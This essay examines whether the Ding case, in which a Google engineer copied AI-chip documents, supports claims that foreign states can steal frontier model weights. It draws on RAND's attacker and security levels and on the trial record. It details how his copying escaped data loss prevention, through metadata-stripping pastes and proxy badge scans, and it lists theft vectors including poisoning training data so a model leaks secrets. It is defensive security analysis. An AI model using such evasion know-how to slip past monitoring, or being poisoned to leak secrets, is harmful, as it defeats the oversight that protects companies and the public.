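# What insider document theft shows about nation-state theft of frontier model weights

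## The argument from stolen documents to stolen weights

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Training one gives a company a very large file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Many people in government and industry worry that a foreign intelligence service will steal the weights or the unpublished methods behind them. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society what mattered most for AI security. The top priority was a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other states.

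Most of the thefts that have become public were simpler ones, in which employees copied their employer's documents. The best-documented case is Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied confidential files in 2022 and 2023, many of them about the company's AI chips. A jury convicted him in January 2026, and in August a judge upheld the verdict of trade secret theft but acquitted him of economic espionage, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Researchers and legislators cite the case as a sign of what a state could do, or is already doing.

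Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument within months of Ding's arrest, in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He is concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI as capable as human experts across a wide range of fields, and thinks American companies guard the secrets needed to build it about as well as a start-up guards its software. The main text cites Ding's theft from Google as an instance of Chinese industrial espionage, "probably just the tip of the iceberg". In a footnote, Aschenbrenner writes that Google "likely has the best security of all the AI labs", yet Ding only had to paste material into the Notes application on his work laptop, turn the notes into PDF files and upload them. He adds that Ding got caught only because he later did conspicuous things, such as launching start-ups in China.

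So the footnote is an argument from the best case. If the strongest defender missed a crude method, weaker defenders would presumably miss it too, and a professional service has better methods. Aschenbrenner lists some of what attackers have done: broken into iPhones with only a phone number, reached an atomic weapons programme not connected to outside networks, and taken 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. He also cites a security expert's estimate that, even after a private company's crash programme of defence, China could probably still steal the weights of an AGI if it made this its first priority. That estimate concerns future ability. On present theft, he quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who said he assumed that "China is getting nightly downloads of all American AI research and code".

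The case came up again at a US Senate hearing in April 2026, four months before the judge threw out the espionage counts. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and is a former OpenAI board member, made a careful version of the argument in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). She sorted AI companies' secrets into models, algorithms, data and hardware, and told the senators that thieves had already taken secrets "in these categories". Her examples were a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal communications (algorithms), the Ding case (hardware) and a breach at the training-data supplier Mercor (data). She gave no example for models, and said only that stealing the weights was "non-trivial but possible".

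Others at the hearing tied the employee directly to the state. Senator Chuck Grassley, the committee's chairman, grouped the Google case with thefts of missile-sensor designs and corn seed. In *Grassley Sounds the Alarm on Chinese Theft of American Intellectual Property* (2026), he said that the people involved act "at the behest of and for the benefit of the Chinese Communist Party". Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer who now helps companies defend against economic espionage, made a similar argument in his *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Ding had openly pitched the stolen designs to investors in China, and Lyons took this as evidence of a system that rewards theft. He described the contest as "a U.S. startup versus the PLA" (China's military).

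### Weights, algorithmic secrets and design documents

These speakers have different stolen goods in mind, and it helps to keep them apart.

*Model weights* are the numbers that a model learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND that most later work builds on, focuses on them because they contain the results of everything expensive in a model's development, including computing power, data and improvements in method. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal.

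*Algorithmic secrets* are unpublished techniques and know-how for building better or cheaper models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's companion to the earlier work, calls them "algorithmic insights" and groups them by the stage at which a developer uses them. Some are used in training, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data. Others improve a model after its main training, or make the finished model run faster and answer better. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and anything already public. Toner points out that such a secret may fit in a single sentence.

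*Design documents* are internal papers on how a company builds and runs its chips, data centres or software. Toner considers chip designs the most sensitive secrets in AI hardware, though of limited use to a thief without access to the most advanced chip factories. Design documents can also contain algorithmic secrets, so this category overlaps with the last one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list confidential design documents, source code, slides and researchers' heads among the places where algorithmic insights are found. A stolen paper on a training method gives away an algorithmic secret, while one on data-centre cooling probably does not.

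### The four premises

None of the proponents sets the argument out step by step. Put in order, it has four premises:

1. An employee copied confidential documents for months, and nobody noticed.
2. Comparable protections guard the weights and the algorithmic secrets.
3. A state service, meaning an intelligence agency or a group working under its direction, can do at least what the employee did.
4. A state service wants the weights and the algorithmic secrets.

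Ding's case supports the first premise. According to Grassley, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages between May 2022 and April 2023. Aschenbrenner uses his footnote mainly to try to infer the second premise from this case, treating Google as representative of every company whose security is no better. He lists famous intrusions to support the third. The fourth draws on Aschenbrenner's claim that a stolen model would save a rival years of work, Lyons's account of Chinese industrial policy, and the 2017 Chinese law, cited by Grassley, that requires citizens and organisations to help with intelligence work when asked.

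Premises 1 to 3 form a chain of comparisons. Let *d* be the difficulty of getting documents past the company's controls, and *w* the difficulty of getting the weights out. Let *e* be what the employee was able to overcome, and *s* what a state service is able to overcome. The employee succeeded, so *e* ≥ *d*. If the protections on the weights are no stronger than those on the documents, *d* ≥ *w*. If the service can do whatever the employee could, *s* ≥ *e*. Together:

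*s* ≥ *e* ≥ *d* ≥ *w*

and the service can take the weights. For algorithmic secrets the same chain runs with a different last term. In both versions it depends on something that no premise states, namely that one yardstick measures all four quantities. Suppose that carrying off a weight file calls for a different skill from copying documents, or that the employee's advantage was of a sort that no foreign service has. Then "more capable" and "harder" stop meaning the same thing from one link to the next.

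Premise 4 concerns what an intelligence service would like to have, so it does not belong in the chain. It matters only when someone infers that a theft has happened from the fact that one could happen.

### Four conclusions

People draw conclusions of very different strength from the Google case. The table lists four of them, with the premises each one needs if it rests on this argument alone.

| Conclusion | Premises | Needed besides |
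|---|---|---|
| A. One company's document controls had a gap | 1 | Nothing |
| B. A state service could steal weights | 1, 2, 3 | One yardstick for documents and weights |
| C. A state service has tried to steal weights | 4 | A reason to think that it acted on the wish |
| D. A state service has stolen weights | 1, 2, 3, 4 | A reason to think that an attempt was made and worked |

Conclusion B is the *capability claim* and conclusion D is the *occurrence claim*. Toner's "non-trivial but possible" and the expert's estimate in Aschenbrenner are both capability claims, the latter about a model that did not yet exist. Andreessen's remark is an occurrence claim, but it concerns research and code, and he offered it as an assumption. Romeo Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025) makes an occurrence claim about the future. It accompanies the scenario *AI 2027*, in which China steals the weights of the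 leading American model early in 2027. *Security Forecast* reports that security professionals polled at workshops had a strong consensus on whether a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030.

The table lists the claims only roughly in order of strength. C does not imply B, because an attempt can fail, and a service could try to steal the weights even if premises 2 and 3 were both false. In practice those premises still tend to matter, because a service is more likely to spend money on an operation it expects to succeed. D implies both B and C, at least for the company and the moment in question.

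Anyone who wants to get to D without evidence of a particular theft has to reason about odds. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding and a service makes *n* independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a one-in-ten chance of success per attempt and ten attempts, the formula gives about 65 per cent. RAND likewise says that many operations of a given class are more likely to produce a success than any single one. The result for D is still a guess, because *p* and *n* are guesses, and it overstates the attacker's chances if the attempts are not independent, for example because the same control stops all of them.

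A documented theft of weights by a state service would establish D, and B and C with it, regardless of Google's document controls, and would make most of this argument unnecessary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, which is why public debate relies so heavily on the employee cases.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defenders

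The chain of comparisons needs a single scale for attackers, and RAND created one in 2024. It deliberately reduces the things that make an attacker dangerous (money, people, skill, time, infrastructure, access) to five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the classes unchanged in 2026.

| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | What the attacker starts with |
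|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | About ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for an insider, legitimate access |
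| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | About 100, in several professions | A year | $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | About 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

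The classes describe individual operations, so the same intelligence agency may run a cheap operation against one company and an enormous one against another. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, and reserves OC5 for the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. "A state service" in premise 3 can therefore mean a service running either an OC4 or an OC5 operation, and the budgets for these differ a hundredfold.

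RAND groups insiders with criminal gangs in OC3 because it judges that a robust defence against either takes a similar investment. Insiders have far less money and expertise than gangs, but far better access.

Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the classes of attacker. A system at SL3 can "likely thwart" a cybercrime syndicate or an insider, and one at SL4 can likely thwart most standard operations by leading state institutions. RAND is more guarded about SL5, saying that someone "could plausibly" claim such a system stops most top-priority operations. RAND attaches no percentages to these phrases, but in his forecast Dean counts a level as reached if the defence has a 95 per cent chance of holding against the matching class of attacker. For weights, he gives the attacker up to two months.

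A company can protect its weights and its algorithmic insights to different degrees, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use WSL for the level of protection for weights and ISL for the level for algorithmic insights. In their example, a company aims for WSL4 but stays at ISL2 because it thinks its weights are the more likely target.

In these terms, premise 1 is that an OC3 attacker, an insider, stole documents. Premise 2 is that the company's WSL and ISL are no higher than whatever level protected those documents. Premise 3 is that OC4 and OC5 include everything in OC3, which follows from RAND's definition of each class as having the capacities of all the classes below it. Conclusion B is then that the company's WSL is below 4 if the service mounts a standard operation, or below 5 if it makes the theft a top priority.

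Dean reached the capability claim by estimating the companies' defences, without starting from a stolen document. In April 2025 he put companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic at WSL2, assuming that about 1,000 of their employees could interact with model weights in their daily research, and thought that Google might be at WSL3.

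## What the Google engineer took and what the courts found

Linwei Ding, whom colleagues called Leon, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. He worked on the software platform for the company's supercomputing data centres. Part of his job was to make machine-learning tasks run efficiently on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most companies use to train AI models.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which replaced a shorter set of charges from March 2024, is the most detailed official account of what Ding did there. An indictment is the prosecution's version of events, but Ding's lawyers disputed few of the basic facts and argued mainly about what they meant. "Yes, Linwei took notes. Yes, he started a business in China," one of them told the jury in January 2026, according to The Wire China, a news magazine that covered the trial at length.

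### Eleven months of uploads

Ding's job gave him access to confidential information about the data centres, including their hardware, the software platform and the AI models they supported, so he didn't need to break into anything. Prosecutors wrote that Google had restricted the papers at the centre of the case to employees whose duties related to them, and Ding was one of those employees.

The Wire China reported that the engineer had kept notes since his first day at the company, some of them personal. For the work notes, he copied text or screenshots from Moma, Google's internal website, into Apple's Notes application on his company laptop. On 21 May 2022 he turned 129 notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google account. He did the same in June and July, uploading nearly 600 documents over the three months. He made the last upload in this series on 2 May 2023.

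Ding began the uploads as his search for a job in China was starting to succeed. He had been talking to a recruiter there since August 2020, but introductions to six companies had led to little. In May 2022, the month of the first upload, he had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu. In June Yuan offered him the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month. In August Yuan asked him whether Moma came with confidentiality requirements. Ding replied that the requirements covered the documents, but no longer covered knowledge after a person had left the job.

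Ding spent most of the following winter in China, where he joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. Several large investors turned the project down, one because it wanted a more detailed explanation of the implementation. He left Rongshu in April 2023, and by the end of May he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology (Zhisuan). It proposed to build software that would make thousands of AI chips work as one supercomputer. MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm that trains and funds start-ups, accepted Zhisuan into its programme and took seven per cent of the company.

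On 24 November 2023 Ding pitched Zhisuan to investors at a MiraclePlus event in Beijing. One of his slides discussed Google's computing platform and promised to "replicate and upgrade it". He had not told Google about either company. Prosecutors said he also deceived MiraclePlus by naming as a reference a Google vice-president he had never met and giving an email address that Ding had set up. They said he downloaded a voice-changing program the day before the reference call.

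### How Google found out

On 2 December 2023, while still in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google's security staff detected 66 files. Some contained information about Google employees, which made the staff suspect that he was about to leave and take colleagues with him. On 8 December Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, questioned him by video at nine in the morning California time, which was one in the morning in China. Fuller testified that the room was very dark and Ding slightly dishevelled.

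Ding told Fuller that he had uploaded the files as evidence of his work and that he did not intend to leave. He then signed a "self-deletion affidavit" stating that he had searched all his devices and accounts for non-public information from his job and had "permanently deleted and/or destroyed all copies". He did not mention the thousand or more files in his other account, and Fuller closed the case.

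That same day, Google's records showed Ding at his office in California because an intern had scanned his badge at the entrance. He had asked her to do this while he was travelling, and she had also done it on 4 and 6 December. She told the court that he never mentioned raising money for a start-up, and that employees quite often scanned badges for one another after Google ordered staff back to the office in 2023.

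Ding made another copy after signing the affidavit on 8 December. He downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. By the time he resigned, he had also booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.

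Around 29 December someone outside the company, whose identity is still not public, told Google about the pitch in Beijing. Google suspended Ding's network access about an hour later, then searched his past activity and found the uploads of 2022 and 2023. The next morning Ding came in on a guest badge, tried repeatedly to log in, and deleted thousands of PDFs from his laptop before Google locked it. FBI agents searched his house on 6 January, the day before his flight. A week later they searched his online accounts and found more than 1,000 confidential Google files still there.

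### What Google logged, flagged and stopped

Google had a data loss prevention system, software that logs, flags or blocks transfers of sensitive files. Prosecutors wrote in the indictment that the system "monitored and logged certain data transfers", but did not mention blocking. The table lists logging, flagging and blocking separately for each of the main events, based on the indictment and the trial reporting.

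| Event | Logged | Flagged at the time | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads of more than 1,000 files, May 2022 to May 2023 | Yes | No | No |
| Upload of 66 files, December 2023 | Yes | Yes, within six days | No, the files had already left |
| Badge scans in California while Ding was in China, December 2023 | Yes, in two sets of records | No | No |
| Attempts to open many internal documents, 28 December 2023 | Yes | No | Only where he lacked permission |
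| Deletion of thousands of PDFs, 29 December 2023 | Yes | Google was already investigating | No, the laptop lock came half an hour later |

Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, explained at the trial why the main series raised no alarm. A Google system called WebProtect looks for contextual information attached to a document, such as identifiers for its authors or the internal folder it came from. Copying and pasting into Notes removed that information, so WebProtect had much less to recognise. Prosecutors wrote that the method "helped DING evade immediate detection". It is less clear whether Ding chose it for that purpose, since he had used Notes for ordinary note-taking for years.

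The volume of data also helped hide his uploads, which nobody would have found by reading through the logs. Google's software for tracking uploads and downloads records about six million events a day. If that rate held over the 346 days of uploads, and each document counted as one event, his 1,255 documents made up roughly one in every 1.7 million events.

But volume cannot explain the outcome on 8 December, which depended on a decision about how far back to look. By then Google had a suspect, and searching one employee's history is a far smaller job than searching everyone's. When staff searched Ding's history three weeks later, they found the uploads straight away. If anyone looked at his older activity before Fuller closed the case, they missed more than a thousand files.

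Google's failure to catch the badge use is harder to explain, because the company had an automatic check for it. If someone used an employee's account in one place while the employee's badge opened a door in another, the system was supposed to generate an "Impossible Location Signal" and notify the security team. The Wire China reported that Google should have known from the laptop's internet address that Ding was in China, but failed to flag the mismatch.

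Detection of the main theft began with a tip from outside Google. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the exfiltration, which is true of the 66 files.

### The numbers and the seven categories

Press reports put the theft at anywhere from 500 files to 14,000 pages. Most of these figures are compatible because they count different things at different stages of the investigation.

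When the U.S. Department of Justice announced the first charges in March 2024, it alleged that Ding had uploaded over 500 confidential files. By February 2025, the figure in the indictment was more than 1,000 unique files. At trial, prosecutors put the total he uploaded at 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*.

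The smaller figures cover only what the prosecution called trade secrets, which were 105 documents totalling 2,425 pages. These made up about 8 per cent of the documents and 17 per cent of the pages. So the "more than 2,000 pages" that Grassley cited in the Senate are only the alleged trade secrets. Ding had uploaded 55 of the 105 documents by the end of July 2022.

The number 105 is the prosecution's. Jurors had to mark on the verdict form which documents they accepted as stolen trade secrets, as Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) explains, and they convicted Ding in all seven of the categories into which prosecutors had sorted them:

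1. Specifications for the four main components of the tensor processing unit (TPU), the AI chip that Google designs for itself.
2. The design, performance and operation of TPU chips, and of the machines and larger systems built from them.
3. Software that manages TPUs and assigns groups of them to different tasks.
4. The design, performance and operation of Google's GPU machines and systems.
5. Software that lets GPUs communicate and assigns groups of them to different tasks.
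6. Specifications for a chip component in Google's SmartNIC, a network card that moves large amounts of data quickly.
7. Networking software for the SmartNIC.

No charge concerns model weights. Ding's job gave him access to information about the AI models that the data centres supported, but models appear in the charges only as things the hardware trains and runs. He took design documents, which did not contain a copy of Gemini, Google's main AI model.

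The two sides disagreed about how useful the documents would be. Prosecutors said the documents would let a competitor "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer that had taken Google more than ten years and millions of dollars. Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence who examined the 105 documents, found it "very implausible" that anyone could replicate the system, or even parts of it, from them. These opinions are partly compatible, because a file can save an engineer months of dead ends without containing enough information to build from. The crime does not require that the thief could rebuild the whole machine.

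### Theft of trade secrets and economic espionage

The indictment charged each category twice, once as theft of trade secrets and once as economic espionage. Both crimes involve taking a trade secret without permission, but they differ in the state of mind that prosecutors have to prove.

*Theft of trade secrets* (18 U.S.C. 1832) requires that the thief intend the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intend or know that the theft will injure the owner. The beneficiary can be a rival company or the thief's own start-up. *Economic espionage* (18 U.S.C. 1831) requires that the thief intend or know that the offence will benefit a foreign government, a foreign instrumentality (roughly, a body that such a government controls) or a foreign agent. The maximum prison term is 10 years for each count of theft and 15 for each count of espionage. The maximum fines are $250,000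 for theft and $5 million for espionage, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage charges, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft and that he had never disclosed the secrets to anyone. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected both arguments, ruling that the statute requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure (Courthouse News, *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets*, 2025). He also read "benefit" broadly, to include a government's reputational, strategic or tactical gains as well as economic ones.

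Under Chhabria's reading of the law, a thief can commit economic espionage without any official knowing that he exists. So even if every count had survived, the verdict would have been evidence about Ding's intentions but would not have shown whether a Chinese intelligence service had done anything.

Chhabria was already unsure about Ding's intent. He thought the charges could go ahead because an internal Zhisuan memo described plans to sell to public universities and municipal governments. Prosecutors had also argued that Ding knew of China's national AI policies and wanted to help the country meet its goals. Chhabria wrote that it "seems dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state, rather than himself through an opportunity the state offered. At a hearing in April 2025, the judge had said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved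 a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

### The verdict and the defence

The trial took 11 days in January 2026. The jury deliberated for about three hours and on 29 January found Ding guilty on all 14 counts.

The prosecutors argued that Ding stole out of ambition, and one of them said he wanted more than his own knowledge could get him. They compared the dates of his uploads with those of his business dealings and argued that he copied more documents when investors asked for more technical detail. To link him to the Chinese government, they relied mostly on events in the autumn of 2023. In November Ding reported that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, would put 10 million yuan into his start-up if the head of MiraclePlus also took part. He met officials of a government-sponsored technology zone in Chongqing. At the MiraclePlus event he listed a state-owned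 supercomputer maker and a government think tank as prospective customers. Around early December he applied to a Shanghai district's talent programme, one of many such programmes that the Chinese authorities use to attract researchers from abroad, and wrote that he would help China match the international level in computing infrastructure.

One of the defence's two main arguments was that Ding had done nothing with the documents. "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them," his lawyer Grant Fondo told the jury. His lawyers said he had copied them to remember his own work. The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone, or had opened the notes after uploading them. Without such evidence, the jury evidently inferred his purpose from his business plans.

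The defense lawyers also argued that the documents were not trade secrets. The law protects a secret only if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it, and the lawyers said that Google had not. They told the jury that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports. Some of the documents carried no confidentiality notice, and Fondo said of Google's labels, "No one seemed to know what the system was." Some of the contents had already appeared in patents.

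This is hard to reconcile with the indictment, in which prosecutors wrote that only a subset of employees with relevant duties could reach the trade secrets. But the defence said "many" of the documents, so both descriptions could be true of different papers. The guilty verdict means the jury thought Google's measures were reasonable, but it does not settle how many people had access. That number matters to anyone who treats the case as a test of Google's best protections, because a document that 160,000 people can open is far from a company's most closely guarded secret.

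### Why the judge threw out the espionage counts

In February 2026, Ding asked for an acquittal or a new trial. He lost on the theft counts. On 29 June, Judge Chhabria wrote of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the documents, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Chhabria left the espionage counts for later because they raised a problem of timing.

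To convict someone of economic espionage, a jury must find that, at the time of the theft, the person intended or knew that it would benefit a foreign government. According to the charges, Ding took the trade secrets between June 2022 and 17 April 2023. The evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September 2023 onwards, about five months after the last theft.

Prosecutors first argued that Ding's later actions showed what he had intended earlier. At a hearing in May, one of them said it would be "remarkable" to hold that no rational juror could think Ding had planned those actions months in advance. Chhabria called that "too great a leap". At a second hearing in June, described in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, he said he found it very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from his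 actions in September or October.

The prosecutors' other approach was to date the theft later, to December 2023, when Ding downloaded the files to his own computer. He was already seeking state-owned customers by then, so if the download was itself a theft, he had the intent when he committed the act. Chhabria doubted that a person could steal the same information twice by moving it to a different medium. He also told the prosecutors that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft of trade secrets. In May they had called the uploads and the download two separate instances of the crime, but in June they called them a continuing course of conduct.

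On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts. He called the case "the rare criminal trial" in which prosecutors had won a conviction without enough evidence on one element, as quoted by Miller (2026) in *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*. In a longer passage from the order, included in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge wrote that nothing in the trial evidence tied Ding's associates in China to the state or suggested that Ding meant to hand the secrets to any official. Even the evidence from late 2023 suggested only that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

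That last point weakens the state link more than the timing does. The five-month gap would matter little if Ding had always planned to sell to state customers, but that plan would still make him a supplier seeking a government's money, not an agent working for it. Chhabria read the trial evidence as pointing to a supplier. He found no sign that Ding acted at the behest of the Chinese Communist Party, although Grassley had told the Senate in April that people in such cases do.

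Ding's clumsiness also counted in his favour. Law360 quotes the words "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" from the ruling. The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) conclude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof that he meant to benefit a foreign government.

An acquittal of this kind means that the evidence fell short. It does not show that no Chinese official knew of Ding or hoped to gain from him, and a criminal trial is poorly suited to finding that out, since prosecutors present only what they can prove in open court. Still, the Justice Department had two years, the contents of his accounts and his messages with his business partners, and it presented no one from the Chinese government who had asked him for anything.

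### Sentence, appeal and sanctions

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year minus a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the same prison term but puts the fine at $25,000. The prison term is far below the ten-year maximum that each of the seven remaining counts carried. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October that Ding is appealing his conviction, so even the theft findings are not yet final.

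On 19 October the State Department then imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a law from January 2023. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists them as Zhisuan, MiraclePlus's management company, the two venture funds it manages, and a partnership wholly owned by one of the funds. The sanctions bar Americans from investing in the five or buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds.

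The sanctions came two months after the acquittal and concern the same theft, but they are consistent with it. The Act, as the State Department described it, covers foreign persons who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, and it requires no link to a foreign government. Each of the five targets is either Ding's own company or part of the investment group that backed it, and none is a state body. Rongshu, which had offered Ding a job while he was copying the documents, is not on the list. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) describes the theft as apparently for the benefit of Chinese firms, which is close to what the judge found.

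### Premise 1 after the trial

Premise 1 was that an employee copied confidential documents for months and nobody noticed. Unless the appeal succeeds, the theft convictions establish beyond reasonable doubt that the employee copied the documents for months.

The second half needs some correction. Google's logs contained the uploads all along, and its staff noticed a later, smaller upload within days. But they missed the main series for 19 months after the first upload, and found it only after a tip about a public event in another country. The evidence supports Aschenbrenner's remark that Ding got caught because he went on to do conspicuous things. If Ding had stayed off the stage in Beijing, he might have been on the 7 January flight with the files in his account and Google's investigation closed.

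The case shows that an employee could steal documents from Google in 2022 and 2023, but one case cannot establish how often such attempts succeed. The number of people who tried and failed is unknown, because a company that catches someone early has little reason to announce it.

The case also shows that Ding had little to overcome. He could already read the documents, and the filter that might have caught the copies depended on labels that disappeared when he pasted the text into another application. So *d*, the difficulty of getting documents past the company's controls, was low. This makes premise 2, the next link in the chain of comparisons, harder to accept. It requires the weights to be no harder to take than the documents were, so the easier Ding's theft looks, the worse the protection of the weights would have to be.

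## How documents, algorithmic secrets and weights differ as things to steal

Premise 2 was that a company guards its weights and algorithmic secrets no better than Google guarded the documents that Ding copied. How well a company can guard something depends partly on what the thing is. An engineer can steal a training trick by memorizing it, but he can't memorize a thousand PDF files, let alone a model's weights.

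RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights is the most detailed study of what this difference means for security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recruited 20 experts for a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten attending in person and ten contributing remotely. The experts judged whether each of RAND's five classes of attacker could feasibly use each method of stealing an insight, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. They also interviewed eight experts and searched the literature for past thefts.

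They ended up with 44 attack vectors, meaning distinct techniques that an attacker can combine in one operation. They took 38 from RAND's 2024 report on weights and added six that are specific to insights:

- drawing a secret out of someone in conversation
- exploiting former employees
- surveillance from outside the organisation
- surveillance from inside it
- reading over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets

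These six matter for insights mainly because people can tell each other insights. The experts rated several of the 44 vectors as feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. They worried most about human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and planted job candidates, and staff who talk too much at conferences.

These ratings are opinions about what could happen, and nobody has counted how often each technique works. The group also leaned heavily towards security, with four security engineers, four security leaders, three specialists in human intelligence attacks and only one participant with expertise in AI research. It should know a good deal about how secrets leak, but it is less well placed to judge how much a leaked idea would help another laboratory.

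### Four properties that expose an asset

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that determine how exposed an insight is: its size and complexity, the number of people with access, its medium and location, and how much outsiders can observe. They wrote the list for insights, but it also works for documents and weights.

| Property | Design document | Training method | Weight file |
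|---|---|---|---|
| Size and complexity | Usually pages of text and diagrams | Anything from a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code | One very large body of numbers |
| People with access | More than 160,000 for many of Ding's documents, according to his lawyers | Everyone who has to apply it, often much of a research team | About 1,000 at a leading company in 2025, by Dean's assumption |
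| Medium and location | Internal websites, laptops, slides | Code, documents, messages, memory | Servers, if the company follows RAND's advice |
| What outsiders can observe | Whatever appears in patents or marketing | Sometimes the whole idea, sometimes nothing | The model's answers, but not its weights |

Small, simple secrets are the hardest to protect because one person can memorise them, while large, complex ones are harder to steal. Ding's documents fall in between, since 14,000 pages are too many to memorise but easy to upload. The next section covers how much a weight file's size protects it.

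If the rough figures for access are close to right, about 160 times as many people could open Google's documents as could work with the weights at a leading company. The figure for Google's documents comes from lawyers who wanted to show that the company had been careless. The number of people who know about a training method varies a great deal. A few researchers can keep an idea to themselves for a while, but engineers have to know about it before they can use it in a product.

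Documents and weights differ most in where they are kept. Ding's copying worked because employees could read the documents. Nobody reads a weight file on a screen, and RAND's benchmark requires weights to be kept off laptops from its second security level upwards. Training methods are much more like Ding's documents in this respect. A thief may be able to get a training recipe by copying the code, stealing the internal documentation or getting a developer to talk.

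Training methods vary most in how much outsiders can observe. Once a company releases a model that reasons at length before answering, competitors can see that this is possible and start working out how to do it. But they may not be able to detect a subtle improvement to training. Outsiders can imitate a released model by training their own on its answers, a technique called distillation, but this does not give them the original weights.

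Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between how valuable a secret is and how unwieldy it is. Their main example of something valuable but easy to pass on is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. Workshop participants thought an idea like this could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

### What a thief can do with each

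A thief who can run stolen weights has a working model immediately and can adapt it to his own purposes without doing any research first. A stolen method doesn't give him a model, but it can improve every model he trains afterwards. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more strategically valuable than any single model.

The figures they cite allow a rough calculation. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Suppose that a thief has computing power *C* and steals methods that put him *m* months ahead of where he would otherwise be. His next training run is then worth as much as a run without those methods on

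*C* × 2^(*m*/8)

Stolen methods worth eight months of progress would double the value of a thief's computing power for each new model, until he or his competitors would have found them anyway. A thief with no computing power would gain nothing from them. One with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need methods worth about 27 months of progress to catch up through stolen methods alone. These figures are averages over a decade, and individual secrets can be worth far more or far less.

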